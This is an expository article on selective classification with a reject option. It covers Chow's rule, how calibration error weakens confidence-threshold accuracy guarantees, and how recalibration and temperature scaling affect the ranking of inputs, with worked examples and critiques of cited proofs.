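# Selective classification with miscalibrated predictors, and the theory of calibration error

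## What do selective classification and calibration mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. It might sort chest x-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. A selective classifier can also abstain, which usually means that a person deals with the input instead. Engineers also call this classification with a reject option, and the idea goes back to the 1950s, when they were building machines to read the characters printed on bank checks. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, describe the usual motive. A pneumonia detector that is right 95% of the time may still be too unreliable for a hospital to run without supervision. The hospital could still let it handle the x-rays it is most likely to get right, and send the others to the radiologist who would have read them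 anyway.

The hard part is picking those x-rays. Most selective classifiers attach a number, the confidence, to each prediction and answer only when that number reaches a threshold. Confidences are calibrated if they match how often the predictions are right, so that 95% of the predictions with 95% confidence are correct. With perfectly calibrated confidences, a threshold of 95% guarantees at least 95% accuracy on the answered inputs. But Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) point out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that most machine-learning models do not produce calibrated probabilities without correction. Anyone who relies on a threshold therefore needs to know how far accuracy can fall below the guaranteed level when the confidences are somewhat wrong.

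### Coverage and selective accuracy

A neural network for classification typically computes one raw score per label. A formula called the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The network predicts the label with the largest number, and that number commonly serves as the confidence. The softmax does not guarantee that this confidence matches how often the network is right.

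Write p for the confidence, the probability that the model gives to its own prediction being correct. Let Z be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let t be the threshold. The model answers when p ≥ t and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

- Coverage, c = P(p ≥ t), is the fraction of inputs on which the model answers.
- Selective accuracy, P(Z = 1 | p ≥ t), is the accuracy on the answered inputs alone. One minus the selective accuracy is the selective risk.

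*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier more generally, as a pair of functions. The classifier chooses the label, and the selection function returns 1 to answer or 0 to abstain. The paper's definition of risk also lets some mistakes count more than others. When all mistakes count equally, it is the same as the selective risk defined above.

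Here are ten invented predictions, sorted by confidence, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7.

| Input | p | Z | t = 0.9 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | answer | answer |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1 | answer | answer |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1 | answer | answer |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0 | answer | answer |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1 | answer | answer |
| 6 | 0.85 | 1 | abstain | answer |
| 7 | 0.80 | 1 | abstain | answer |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0 | abstain | answer |
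| 9 | 0.64 | 1 | abstain | abstain |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | abstain | abstain |
| Coverage c | | | 5/10 = 50% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Selective accuracy | | | 4/5 = 80% | 6/8 = 75% |

Without abstention, the model gets seven out of ten right. Answering fewer inputs improves accuracy here, but not at every step. A threshold of 0.92 would drop input 5, which the model got right, and selective accuracy would fall back to three out of four. Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it increases selective accuracy only if the model is less accurate on the inputs it drops than on the ones it keeps.

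If the threshold is so high that the model answers nothing, selective accuracy is undefined, because its denominator, the number of answered inputs, is zero. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, leaves the risk undefined rather than setting it to zero, which would make a useless system look perfect. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets the measured accuracy to zero.

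Lowering t traces a curve of risk against coverage, and a designer has to choose a point on it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between maximizing coverage while keeping risk below a set limit and minimizing risk while keeping coverage above a set minimum. A hospital with a safety standard would probably set the risk limit, while an office with a limited number of human reviewers would probably set the minimum coverage.

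### Chow's rule

An older way to choose the threshold starts from costs. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, developed it in 1957 for machines that read characters in magnetic ink, and returned to it in 1970. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers. Chow assigned a cost to a correct reading, a rejection, and each kind of misreading, since mistaking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than mistaking it for a nine. The best machine is the one with the lowest expected cost.

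The rule becomes very simple when all mistakes cost the same. Say that a mistake costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and abstaining costs k, somewhere between 0 and 1. Let q be the true probability that the model's prediction is correct for the input at hand. Answering costs 1 − q on average and abstaining costs k, so the model should answer when

1 − q < k, or equivalently q > 1 − k.

The two choices are equally good when the two sides are equal, so the threshold is t = 1 − k. If correcting a misread check costs $20 and having a clerk look at it costs $1, then k = 0.05 and the machine should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. (Chow used t for k, so his threshold on the probability is 1 − t.) With several labels, the machine takes the most probable one and compares its probability with the same threshold.

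Chow's 1970 paper gives a small example with two equally common classes. Measurements from class A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those from class B between 0.5 and 2.5. The classes overlap from 0.5 to 1, and outside that range the measurement determines the class. In the overlap, A is twice as likely as B, so the best guess is A and q is 2/3. The overlap holds 3/8 of all inputs. If the penalty for abstaining is less than 1/3, the machine should abstain on the whole overlap, which leaves a coverage of 5/8 and no errors. If the penalty is more than 1/3, the machine should classify every input, and it will be wrong on 1/8 of them.

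Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule is optimal when a designer fixes a target risk or a target coverage instead of costs. The classifier answers when the probability of error is below some cutoff, and may toss a weighted coin for inputs exactly at the cutoff. Only the position of the cutoff changes. It can be higher than the target risk, because very safe inputs can make up for doubtful ones. In Chow's example, a designer who wants 87.5% accuracy overall can answer every input, including those in the overlap, where the machine is right only two times in three.

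All of this makes the strong assumption that the true probabilities, q, are known. If they are, a designer doesn't even need labelled test data, because Chow showed in 1970 that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell examined this method for normally distributed classes in a 1972 paper, also in Agrawala's collection. They found that when the designer has to estimate the parameters of those distributions from samples, the calculated error rate is too low. Chow himself warned in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to get, and in 1970 that designers seldom know the underlying distributions completely.

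According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class can do better. For example, if a model is overconfident when it predicts a 7 and underconfident when it predicts a 1, a single threshold accepts too many wrong 7s and rejects too many correct 1s. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) also objects that the probabilities Chow assumed were known are usually unknown in real problems.

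Some errors in the probabilities don't affect the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of 1 − k the true probability lies. If the abstention cost k is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.8, so a model that estimates 0.96 when the true probability is 0.88 still makes the right decision. Estimating 0.82 when the true probability is 0.78 is an error half as large, but it makes the model predict when it should abstain.

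### Perfect calibration

Since nobody can observe q for a single input, a weaker requirement has taken its place, one that concerns groups of predictions. Take a yes-or-no question first, and let f be the probability that a model gives to "yes". The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

P(the answer is yes | f = v) = v.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate calibration with an automated diagnosis system that gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.1 probability of cancer. If the system is calibrated, about 100 of them have cancer.

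With more than two labels there are several things one might want to calibrate. Suppose a system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. One could demand that all these figures match the observed frequencies. A selective classifier that only has to decide whether to release its top prediction can manage with less. Kumar and colleagues show how to reduce the problem to a yes-or-no question, namely whether the top prediction is correct. The probability of the top label becomes p, the answer becomes Z, and perfect calibration means

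P(Z = 1 | p = v) = v for every value v of the confidence.

The reduction loses information. In the tumor example, the calibration of p concerns only the 50% figure, so p could be calibrated even if the 10% chance of an aggressive cancer were badly wrong. Information is lost even with just two labels. Suppose a model outputs f = 0.9 for half of its inputs and f = 0.1 for the other half, while the true frequencies of "yes" are 0.95 and 0.15, so both values of f are wrong. The model predicts "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second, with a confidence of 0.9 each time, and it is right 95% and 85% of the time. The average is exactly 90%, so p is calibrated. However, if f is calibrated for a yes-or-no question, the confidence in the more likely answer is calibrated too.

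Calibration is different from accuracy. Kumar and colleagues give the standard example, a set of images of which half show dogs and half show cats. A model that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than a coin flip. Letting it abstain does not help, because it never answers if the threshold is above 0.5, and otherwise it always answers and is right half the time. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the output and the label, does reflect this failure. It is 0.25 for this model, although the calibration error is zero. A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right on 99% of images but always reports a confidence of 0.6.

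The usefulness of abstention also depends on how well a model's confidence separates easy inputs from hard ones, which calibration and accuracy together do not determine. For example, two calibrated models might both be right 80% of the time, but one reports 0.8 for every input, while the other reports 0.99 for half of the inputs and 0.61 for the rest. At a threshold of 0.95, the first model answers nothing, while the second answers half of its inputs and is right on 99% of them.

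These examples also show that calibration is weaker than what Chow assumed. Chow's q is specific to one input, while calibration requires only that q average to p over all inputs with the same confidence p. Someone who sees only p can still apply Chow's reasoning, because the average loss from answering is 1 − p, and the best threshold is again 1 − k. Someone who sees more of the input may be able to do better.

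### A probability or an ordering

People use confidences in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can read a confidence as a probability, so that 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right. Or they can use confidences only to rank inputs from most to least reliable, and answer as far down the list as seems safe.

With a suitable threshold, selective classification depends only on how the confidence scores rank the inputs. If we halve every confidence in the table above and lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.45, the model answers the same five inputs, with the same coverage of 50% and selective accuracy of 80%, although the scores now mean something different as probabilities. The score does not have to be a probability, and lower scores can be better. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses an uncertainty score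 and lets the language model answer when the score is at or below the threshold. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes a thresholded score's performance in terms of how well it ranks inputs by likely correctness. Franc and colleagues show that a score that puts inputs in the same order as their true risk of error is enough to build the best selection rule, given the right cutoff.

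An ordering determines which inputs to answer first, but not where to set the threshold for answering. For models whose probabilities are not calibrated, Joren and colleagues mention the alternative of treating the output as a score and tuning the threshold on a calibration set, which is labelled data kept apart from training. The designer can then measure accuracy on that data instead of relying on the model's probabilities being correct.

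A threshold found this way suits the purpose for which the designer chose it, but believable probabilities are more useful when the cost of abstaining varies. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form where this cost, k, can differ from one input to the next. A second opinion may be cheap for one patient and expensive for another, so k might be 0.05 in one case and 0.3 in the other. With true probabilities, the rule immediately gives a threshold of 0.95 for the first patient and 0.7 for the second. If the hospital had only a ranking, it would have to go back to labelled data to find a new cutoff for each cost.

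## What does a confidence threshold guarantee, and how much does miscalibration take away?

If a model is perfectly calibrated and answers only when its confidence p is at least t, then at least a fraction t of its answers are right. Joren and colleagues call this a standard result and prove it in a few lines. The proof uses calibration in only one step, so miscalibration affects the guarantee through that step.

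### The theorem and its proof

Joren and colleagues state the theorem for yes-or-no questions. Their model outputs a probability of "yes", and their rule has a parameter τ. The system answers "yes" when the probability is above 1 − τ, answers "no" when it is below τ, and abstains in between. Either way, the confidence in the chosen answer is above 1 − τ, so 1 − τ is the threshold t. A hospital that wants 95% accuracy would set τ = 0.05. (One figure caption in the paper has the direction wrong: a smaller τ means fewer answers, not more.)

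The proof treats "yes" and "no" answers separately. If an input gets a "yes", its predicted probability of "yes" is at least t. By calibration, a fraction v of the inputs with predicted probability v are "yes", so "yes" answers are right at least a fraction t of the time. If an input gets a "no", its predicted probability of "yes" is at most 1 − t, so "no" answers are also right at least a fraction t of the time. Selective accuracy is a weighted average of these two accuracies, so it is at least t.

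With the confidence p and the correctness indicator Z, the argument fits on one line. Write E[Z | p ≥ t] for the average of Z over the answered inputs. Then

selective accuracy = E[Z | p ≥ t] = E[p | p ≥ t] ≥ t.

The second equality requires calibration. The last step holds because an average of numbers that are all at least t is at least t. The accuracy equals the mean confidence of the accepted inputs, so it is usually higher than the theorem's lower bound of t. If a calibrated model's accepted confidences are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, a threshold of 0.8 gives 90% accuracy. The accuracy is exactly 80% only if every accepted input has a confidence of 0.8.

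The one-line version assumes less than the original and proves less. If the probability of "yes" is calibrated, "yes" answers and "no" answers are each right at least a fraction t of the time, whereas if only p is calibrated, the theorem guarantees this only for the two combined. The earlier model, which had a confidence of 0.9 throughout and was right on 95% of its "yes" answers and 85% of its "no" answers, satisfies the theorem at t = 0.9, but someone who receives a "no" has less reason to trust it.

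Joren and colleagues add that the result holds only to the degree that the model is calibrated. They don't quantify this dependence, but it isn't hard to work out.

### From calibration error to lost accuracy

For any input, Z = p + (Z − p). Averaging both sides over the answered inputs gives an equation that is true of every model, calibrated or not:

selective accuracy = E[p | p ≥ t] + E[(Z − p)·1{p ≥ t}] / c.

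The indicator 1{p ≥ t} is 1 for answered inputs and 0 for the others. The second expectation is over all inputs, so dividing it by the coverage c gives the average over answered inputs.

We can check this with the table of ten invented predictions. At t = 0.9 the model answers five inputs, with a mean confidence of 0.952. Four answers are right, so Z − p adds up to 4 − 4.76 = −0.76. That is −0.076 per input over all ten, and dividing by the coverage c = 0.5 gives −0.152. Adding this to the mean confidence gives 0.952 − 0.152 = 0.8, which matches the selective accuracy of four out of five.

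The first term is at least t for any model, so only the second term can make accuracy fall below the threshold. With labelled data, the second term can be measured directly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this for language models, comparing mean confidence with accuracy on the retained questions at abstention rates from 5% to 90%. Someone who knows only a summary of the model's calibration has to bound the second term instead, and there are three natural bounds.

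The first uses the cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, define as the largest absolute value that E[(Z − p)·1{p in I}] takes over all intervals I of confidence. (They write it for forecasts of any yes-or-no event. Here the event is that the prediction is correct.) The accepted confidences form one such interval, from t to 1, so the second term can't be lower than minus the cutoff error divided by c. Hence

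selective accuracy ≥ t − cutoff error / c.

The second bound uses the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels. Gaps of opposite sign can cancel inside an interval, but they can't cancel in the ECE, and the ECE also counts the gaps outside the interval. It is therefore at least as large as the cutoff error, and

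selective accuracy ≥ t − ECE / c.

The third bound needs a stronger assumption, that the gap is at most ε at every confidence level. Inputs with confidence v are then right at least a fraction v − ε of the time. Averaging over the levels from t upward gives

selective accuracy ≥ t − ε,

and the coverage drops out. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, call a recalibration method conditionally calibrated if it achieves such a uniform gap with high probability.

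An example from their paper shows how much the bounds can differ. A model outputs 0.2 for 90% of inputs, where the true frequency is 0.3, and 0.8 for the other 10%, where the true frequency is 0.6. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. Suppose these outputs are the confidences of a classifier with many labels that answers only when its confidence is 0.8. The uniform gap is 0.2, so the third bound gives 60%, which is the true accuracy. The ECE bound is 0.8 − 0.11/0.1, which is below zero and therefore uninformative. The cutoff error is 0.09, and its bound is also below zero. Most of the miscalibration is on inputs the model declines to answer, where it doesn't affect the accuracy of the answers, but ECE and cutoff error both include it.

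One remedy is to measure calibration only where the model answers. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) defines a selective calibration error that does this. Its simplest version is the average absolute gap over accepted inputs, and selective accuracy is at least t minus that number, without dividing by c. In the example the number is 0.2, and the bound is again exact. The paper also proves that, for any minimum coverage, some selection rule meets it and makes the calibration error on accepted inputs no larger than the calibration error over all inputs. A plain confidence threshold may not achieve this. In the example, the calibration error rises from 0.11 over all inputs to 0.2 over the accepted ones.

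### Why strict thresholds are fragile

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 x-rays through a model with a confidence threshold of 0.95. The model answers 500 of them, all with a confidence of exactly 0.95, and abstains on the other 9,500, where its confidences are lower and perfectly calibrated. If the 500 were calibrated too, 475 answers would be right, but only 275 are. The model's ECE is 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.02, which most people would probably consider good, but its accuracy on the x-rays it answers is 55%.

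The bound also gives 0.95 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.55. This model has the stated threshold, coverage and ECE and meets the bound exactly, so no bound based on only those three values can be tighter. The cutoff error is also 0.02, so using it instead of the ECE doesn't improve the bound here.

A model this badly calibrated at the top of its range and perfectly calibrated everywhere else is unlikely to arise by accident, but someone could have a reason to build one. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) considers a predictor designed to influence someone's decisions within a fixed ECE limit, and proves that the best strategy puts the miscalibration in the tails of the prediction range. A vendor who has to meet an ECE target and earns more when customers accept more predictions would have a similar incentive.

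Dividing by the coverage c makes strict thresholds fragile. Raising t lowers c, so the same total calibration error may fall on fewer answers. The next table gives the ECE bound for a hypothetical model with an ECE of 0.02.

| Threshold t | Coverage c | Largest loss, 0.02/c | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 3.3 points | 76.7% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 5 points | 85% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 8 points | 87% |
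| 0.99 | 5% | 40 points | 59% |

Moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 28 points. Keeping the possible loss of accuracy within one point at 5% coverage would require an ECE of at most 0.0005. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) built test cases from 176 real yes-or-no classifiers, many of them well calibrated, and the median calibration error was 0.012. At 10% coverage, an error of that size could lower accuracy by 12 points.

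Actual accuracy need not fall along with the guarantee. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that raising the threshold can't increase selective risk as long as less confident predictions are never more accurate than more confident ones. This condition is much weaker than calibration. A model that always overstates its accuracy by ten points can satisfy it, and raising the threshold would still make its answers more reliable, though their accuracy would stay below the stated level. But a small ECE doesn't ensure that the condition holds. In the hospital example, the model could be right on 90% of the x-rays it labels with a confidence of 0.9, in which case lowering the threshold to include them would improve accuracy.

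A uniform gap matters more when the target is strict. At t = 0.99, the theorem permits an error rate of 1%, and a gap of 0.01 doubles that to 2%. At t = 0.8, the same gap raises the permitted error rate only from 20% to 21%. In general, a gap of ε multiplies the permitted error rate by 1 + ε/(1 − t), so at a target of 99.9%, a gap of 0.01 multiplies it by eleven. A designer can keep the original target by raising the threshold to t + ε, but for a 99% target and a gap of 0.02, this would require confidences above 1.

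### Overconfidence and underconfidence

The bounds so far treat all miscalibration as harmful, although the direction of the error makes a big difference. A model is overconfident at a given level if its predictions there are right less often than its confidence indicates, and underconfident if they are right more often. Berta and colleagues prove that the average absolute calibration error is exactly the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part. Only the first can push selective accuracy below t, so the ECE bound can be tightened to

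selective accuracy ≥ t − (overconfident part) / c.

If the hospital knew that overconfidence made up only 0.005 of its model's ECE of 0.02, the guarantee at 5% coverage would rise from 55% to 85%. But the estimates that Berta and colleagues propose for the two parts of the ECE are, on average, no larger than the true values, so a low estimate of overconfidence doesn't prove that there is little of it.

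Underconfidence reduces coverage instead. Suppose a model reports 0.9 on 30% of its inputs and is right on 97% of them. A threshold of 0.95 sends them all to a radiologist, even though the model's answers were accurate enough to release. This causes no wrong diagnoses, but the radiologist reads many x-rays the model could have handled. The model described earlier that is right on 99% of images and always reports 0.6 is an extreme case, since it answers nothing at any threshold above 0.6.

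Averaging a signed gap over the wrong inputs can also mislead. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that mean confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.027 over all of a model's decisions, because underconfidence on some types of decision partly cancelled overconfidence on others. For one type, 240 of the 270 items had confidences above 0.8, and in that range the gap was 0.23. The paper concludes that a threshold of 0.9 would not avoid the problem. This is likely, although a single bin from 0.8 to 1 can't show how large the gap is above 0.9.

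The exact formula adds up signed gaps, so overconfidence on some accepted inputs can cancel underconfidence on others without affecting overall accuracy. The cancellation does matter to a user who mostly asks the types of question on which the model is overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to be overconfident on a set of logical reasoning questions and on a test of spotting hallucinations. On another test, with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew as the task got harder, and the models tended towards underconfidence as it got easier. With a single threshold, such a model would probably release too many wrong answers to hard questions and withhold too many right answers to easy ones.

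### The cost of using estimates in Chow's rule

Franc and colleagues show that Chow's rule remains optimal with estimated probabilities if they equal the true ones. When they differ, the regret is the extra expected loss. As before, a mistake has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of k, and q is the true probability of being right. The symbol q̂ denotes the estimate of q.

Take an input where the model answers but should have abstained, so that q < 1 − k ≤ q̂. Answering costs 1 − q on average instead of k, and the difference, (1 − k) − q, is at most q̂ − q. If the model abstains when it should have answered, the same reasoning with the signs reversed limits the extra cost to q − q̂. If both numbers are on the same side of the cutoff, the extra cost is zero. So, for a given choice of label,

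regret ≤ E|q̂ − q|.

(For a yes-or-no question, the limit doubles if the estimates can also make the model choose the wrong label.) For example, let k = 0.05, and suppose the model estimates 0.97 for an input whose true probability is 0.93. The model answers, with an expected loss of 0.07, when abstaining would have given a loss of 0.05. The regret is 0.02, half the estimation error.

Herbei and Wegkamp improved on this in 2006 by taking into account how many inputs lie close to the cutoff. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) summarize the result for yes-or-no questions in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*. How fast the plug-in rule's expected loss approaches the minimum depends on how well the model estimates the true probability of "yes" and how often that probability is near k or 1 − k, where the best decision changes. Their margin condition requires the true probability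 to be within a distance s of either point for at most a fraction A·s^α of inputs, for some constants A and α.

It's easy to see why this helps. Suppose every estimate is within a small distance δ of the truth. The model can then make a wrong decision only on inputs whose true probability is within δ of a cutoff. By the margin condition there are at most 2A·δ^α of these, and each costs at most δ extra, so

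regret ≤ 2A·δ^(1+α).

When the true probabilities are spread fairly evenly around the cutoffs, α is 1, and halving the estimation error divides this bound by four.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) proves a similar bound for a designer who caps how often the model abstains instead of setting a cost. The bound again raises the estimation error to a power greater than 1, and it adds a term for estimating the abstention region from unlabelled data. The paper's lower bound shows that the method is close to the best possible. However, the estimation error shrinks only at a rate of about n^(−β/(2β+D)), where n is the number of labelled examples, D the number of input dimensions and β the smoothness of the true probability. With β = 1 and a million examples, this factor is about 0.03 for two dimensions but 0.53 for twenty, ignoring constants and logarithms. It is therefore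 hard to estimate q well for every input when the inputs have many dimensions, as x-rays do.

Calibration is a weaker condition. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that it is enough for someone who decides from the predictions alone. When calibration is imperfect, Rossellini and colleagues bound the regret for a general choice between two actions. Chow's choice between answering and abstaining fits their setup with a threshold of 1 − k, because the two losses differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the decision. The regret of answering when p ≥ 1 − k is at most the ECE relative to the best rule based on p alone. It is at most twice the cutoff error relative to the best rule that answers above a single cutoff, always answers, or never answers.

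Neither bound divides by c, because regret is averaged over all inputs, including those on which the model abstains. Regret can therefore be small even when a strict threshold releases many wrong answers. In the hospital example with k = 0.05, the 500 answered x-rays have an average cost of 0.45 each instead of 0.05, which is a regret of 0.02 when averaged over all 10,000. That equals the ECE, as the bound allows, even though 45% of the released answers are wrong. *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning* (2015) makes a related objection to the cost-based approach, which does not control how often the classifier answers and so makes it harder to compare two classifiers on the inputs they label. A designer with a safety standard for released answers should therefore look at the bounds on selective accuracy, even if the regret is tiny.

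### What even perfect calibration leaves out

The theorem concerns an average over accepted inputs, so the model can still work badly for one group of them. Suppose 10% of the accepted x-rays come from an older scanner and the model is right on only 70% of them. If it is right on about 97.8% of the rest, the overall accuracy is still 95%. The model can also be perfectly calibrated if it gives every accepted x-ray a confidence of 0.95. Joren and colleagues warn that abstention may worsen differences in accuracy or coverage between groups of people.

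Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to guarantee. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but a doctor who knew the risk might choose a very different care plan. A system that releases only the predicted label would omit the risk, which is more useful, even if it met its accuracy target.

The theorem also doesn't determine how many inputs the model will answer. When Joren and colleagues tested a network that identified flycatchers, a family of birds, it answered 82.7% of the test cases at a threshold of 0.9 and none at 0.95. On a melanoma task, the same kind of network answered none even at 0.8. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) calls a system that always abstains "trivially safe" and counts a breach of the risk limit only if the system accepts at least one input.

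More data on the same model won't necessarily fix this, because even a perfectly calibrated model may have no inputs on which it is 95% sure. The hospital would then need a better model or a lower target. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reviews methods that limit selective risk with a stated level of confidence and finds that they maximize or report coverage without also guaranteeing it. For safety-critical engineering, the paper proposes requiring a system to keep its risk below one limit and its coverage above another before anyone relies on it.

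## Does better calibration make a selective classifier more accurate?

Recalibration changes a trained model's confidences so that they match observed frequencies. It can make the answers above a given confidence threshold more accurate, but usually only because the model then answers fewer inputs. For example, an engineer might recalibrate an overconfident model with three confidence levels by replacing each level with the accuracy measured at that level.

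| Confidence before | Confidence after | Share of inputs | Coverage down to this level | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 30% | 30% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 40% | 100% | 82.9% |

Before the correction, a threshold of 0.95 lets the model answer 60% of inputs, and 91.5% of the answers are right. Afterwards, accuracy at the same threshold is 95%, matching the threshold, but the model answers only 30% of inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.99 without recalibrating would have given exactly the same result. The correction changes which threshold leads to each row of the table but leaves the last two columns unchanged.

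Any strictly increasing correction to the confidence scores preserves their ranking, so it leaves the accuracy-coverage curve unchanged. It therefore doesn't help a designer who picks the threshold on labelled data to reach a set coverage. It helps a lot if the designer interprets the threshold as a probability of being correct or derives it from costs.

Some popular corrections are not strictly increasing. Histogram binning replaces every confidence within a range with the average accuracy in that range, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function with flat stretches, so both create ties. If a bin merged the top two levels in the table, all those inputs would have a confidence of 0.915, and the model could no longer pick out the 30% on which it is right 95% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot first list both methods among those that preserve the order, but then correctly advise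 against binning because it destroys the order inside each bin.

Recalibration can also improve the order. In the earlier hospital example, the model was right on only 55% of the x-rays it labelled with a confidence of 0.95, and might have been right on 90% of those it labelled 0.9. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy measured there would move the first group below the second. In general, ranking by the true accuracy at each confidence level gives the best order possible from p alone. This order differs from the model's own only where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

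### How temperature scaling can reorder inputs

The most widely used correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidences and one below 1 raises them. With two labels, the confidence becomes 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the higher score minus the lower one. This increases with d at every temperature, so the ranking of inputs by confidence never changes.

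With more labels, the confidence depends on the lead over each rival:

p = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−d_j/T)), where d_j is the lead over rival label j.

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three labels. For one input, the top label's logit is 1 higher than both of the others. For another, it is only 0.1 higher than one label's and 3 higher than the other's. At temperature T = 1 the inputs' confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so their ranking reverses. This happens because confidence at a low temperature depends almost entirely on the gap to the closest label, and raising the temperature gives more weight to labels further behind.

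If the confidences of two inputs cross once between a temperature of 1 and the chosen T, their order is reversed at T. In the example, the confidences are equal at a temperature of about 1.7, and the order stays reversed at every higher temperature. The paper concludes that such swaps affect a vanishingly small subset of inputs because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures, but this doesn't follow, since a pair can stay swapped after the crossing. Only experiments can show how many pairs are swapped.

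### The gap to a perfect ranking

To measure how much a better order could help, Rabanser and Papernot compare a model with an imaginary oracle that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy without abstention is a, the oracle's selective accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The selective classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the model's at the same coverage. Seven of the ten invented predictions in the table are correct, so a = 0.7. At 50% coverage, the oracle's accuracy is 100% and the model's is 80%, a gap of 20 points. At 80% coverage, the oracle's accuracy is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% and the model's is 75%, a gap of 12.5 points.

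Real models can't always match the oracle's accuracy, even with the best possible confidences. Chow's machine with two overlapping classes used the true probabilities and was right on 7/8 of inputs. At a coverage of 7/8, the oracle makes no mistakes. To reach that coverage, the machine has to accept two thirds of the inputs in the overlap, where it is right only two times in three, so its selective accuracy is 19/21, or about 90.5%. No confidence score could raise this to the oracle's level, because the measurement can't be used to tell which guesses in the overlap are right.

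Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

- Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.
- Approximation error is meant to capture how far the model's own labels fall short of that classifier.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted fraction c with the fraction c on which the model is most likely to be right.
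- Sampling error comes from measuring the gap on n test inputs, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- The remaining slack includes imperfect training and changes in the data.

The paper's theorem states that the gap in the whole population is at most the sum of label noise, ranking error and approximation error, which is false as printed. Suppose 30% of labels are "yes" whatever the input, and a poor classifier always predicts "yes". At 30% coverage the oracle is always right and the classifier is right 30% of the time, so the gap is 0.7. Label noise is 0.3, because the best classifier always predicts "no" and is wrong 30% of the time. The ranking error is zero, since all inputs are equally doubtful. The paper defines approximation error as the average difference between the probability that the classifier is right and the probability of "yes". These are equal for a classifier that always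 predicts "yes", so the approximation error is zero and the sum is only 0.3. The approximation error should be 0.4, the difference between the best classifier's 70% accuracy and this classifier's 30%.

The proof fails where it bounds the oracle's advantage over the best real ranking. It replaces this advantage, which is usually nonzero, with the average over accepted inputs of the probability of being right minus the correctness indicator Z. That average is always zero. Redefining approximation error as the shortfall from the best classifier makes the inequality true but nearly uninformative, because noise and approximation error then add up to the whole selective risk, which the gap can never exceed.

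A line earlier in the same proof does hold exactly. Let B(c) be the highest selective accuracy at coverage c that any ranking based on the inputs could achieve with the model's labels. Then

gap = (oracle accuracy − B(c)) + (B(c) − selective accuracy).

The second bracket is the ranking error. The first is zero if the labels have no noise, because the inputs then determine which predictions are correct. So even a weak model could match the oracle on noise-free data if its confidence were lower on every mistake than on every correct prediction. Recalibration doesn't change the labels, so it can narrow the gap only by changing how the predictions are ranked.

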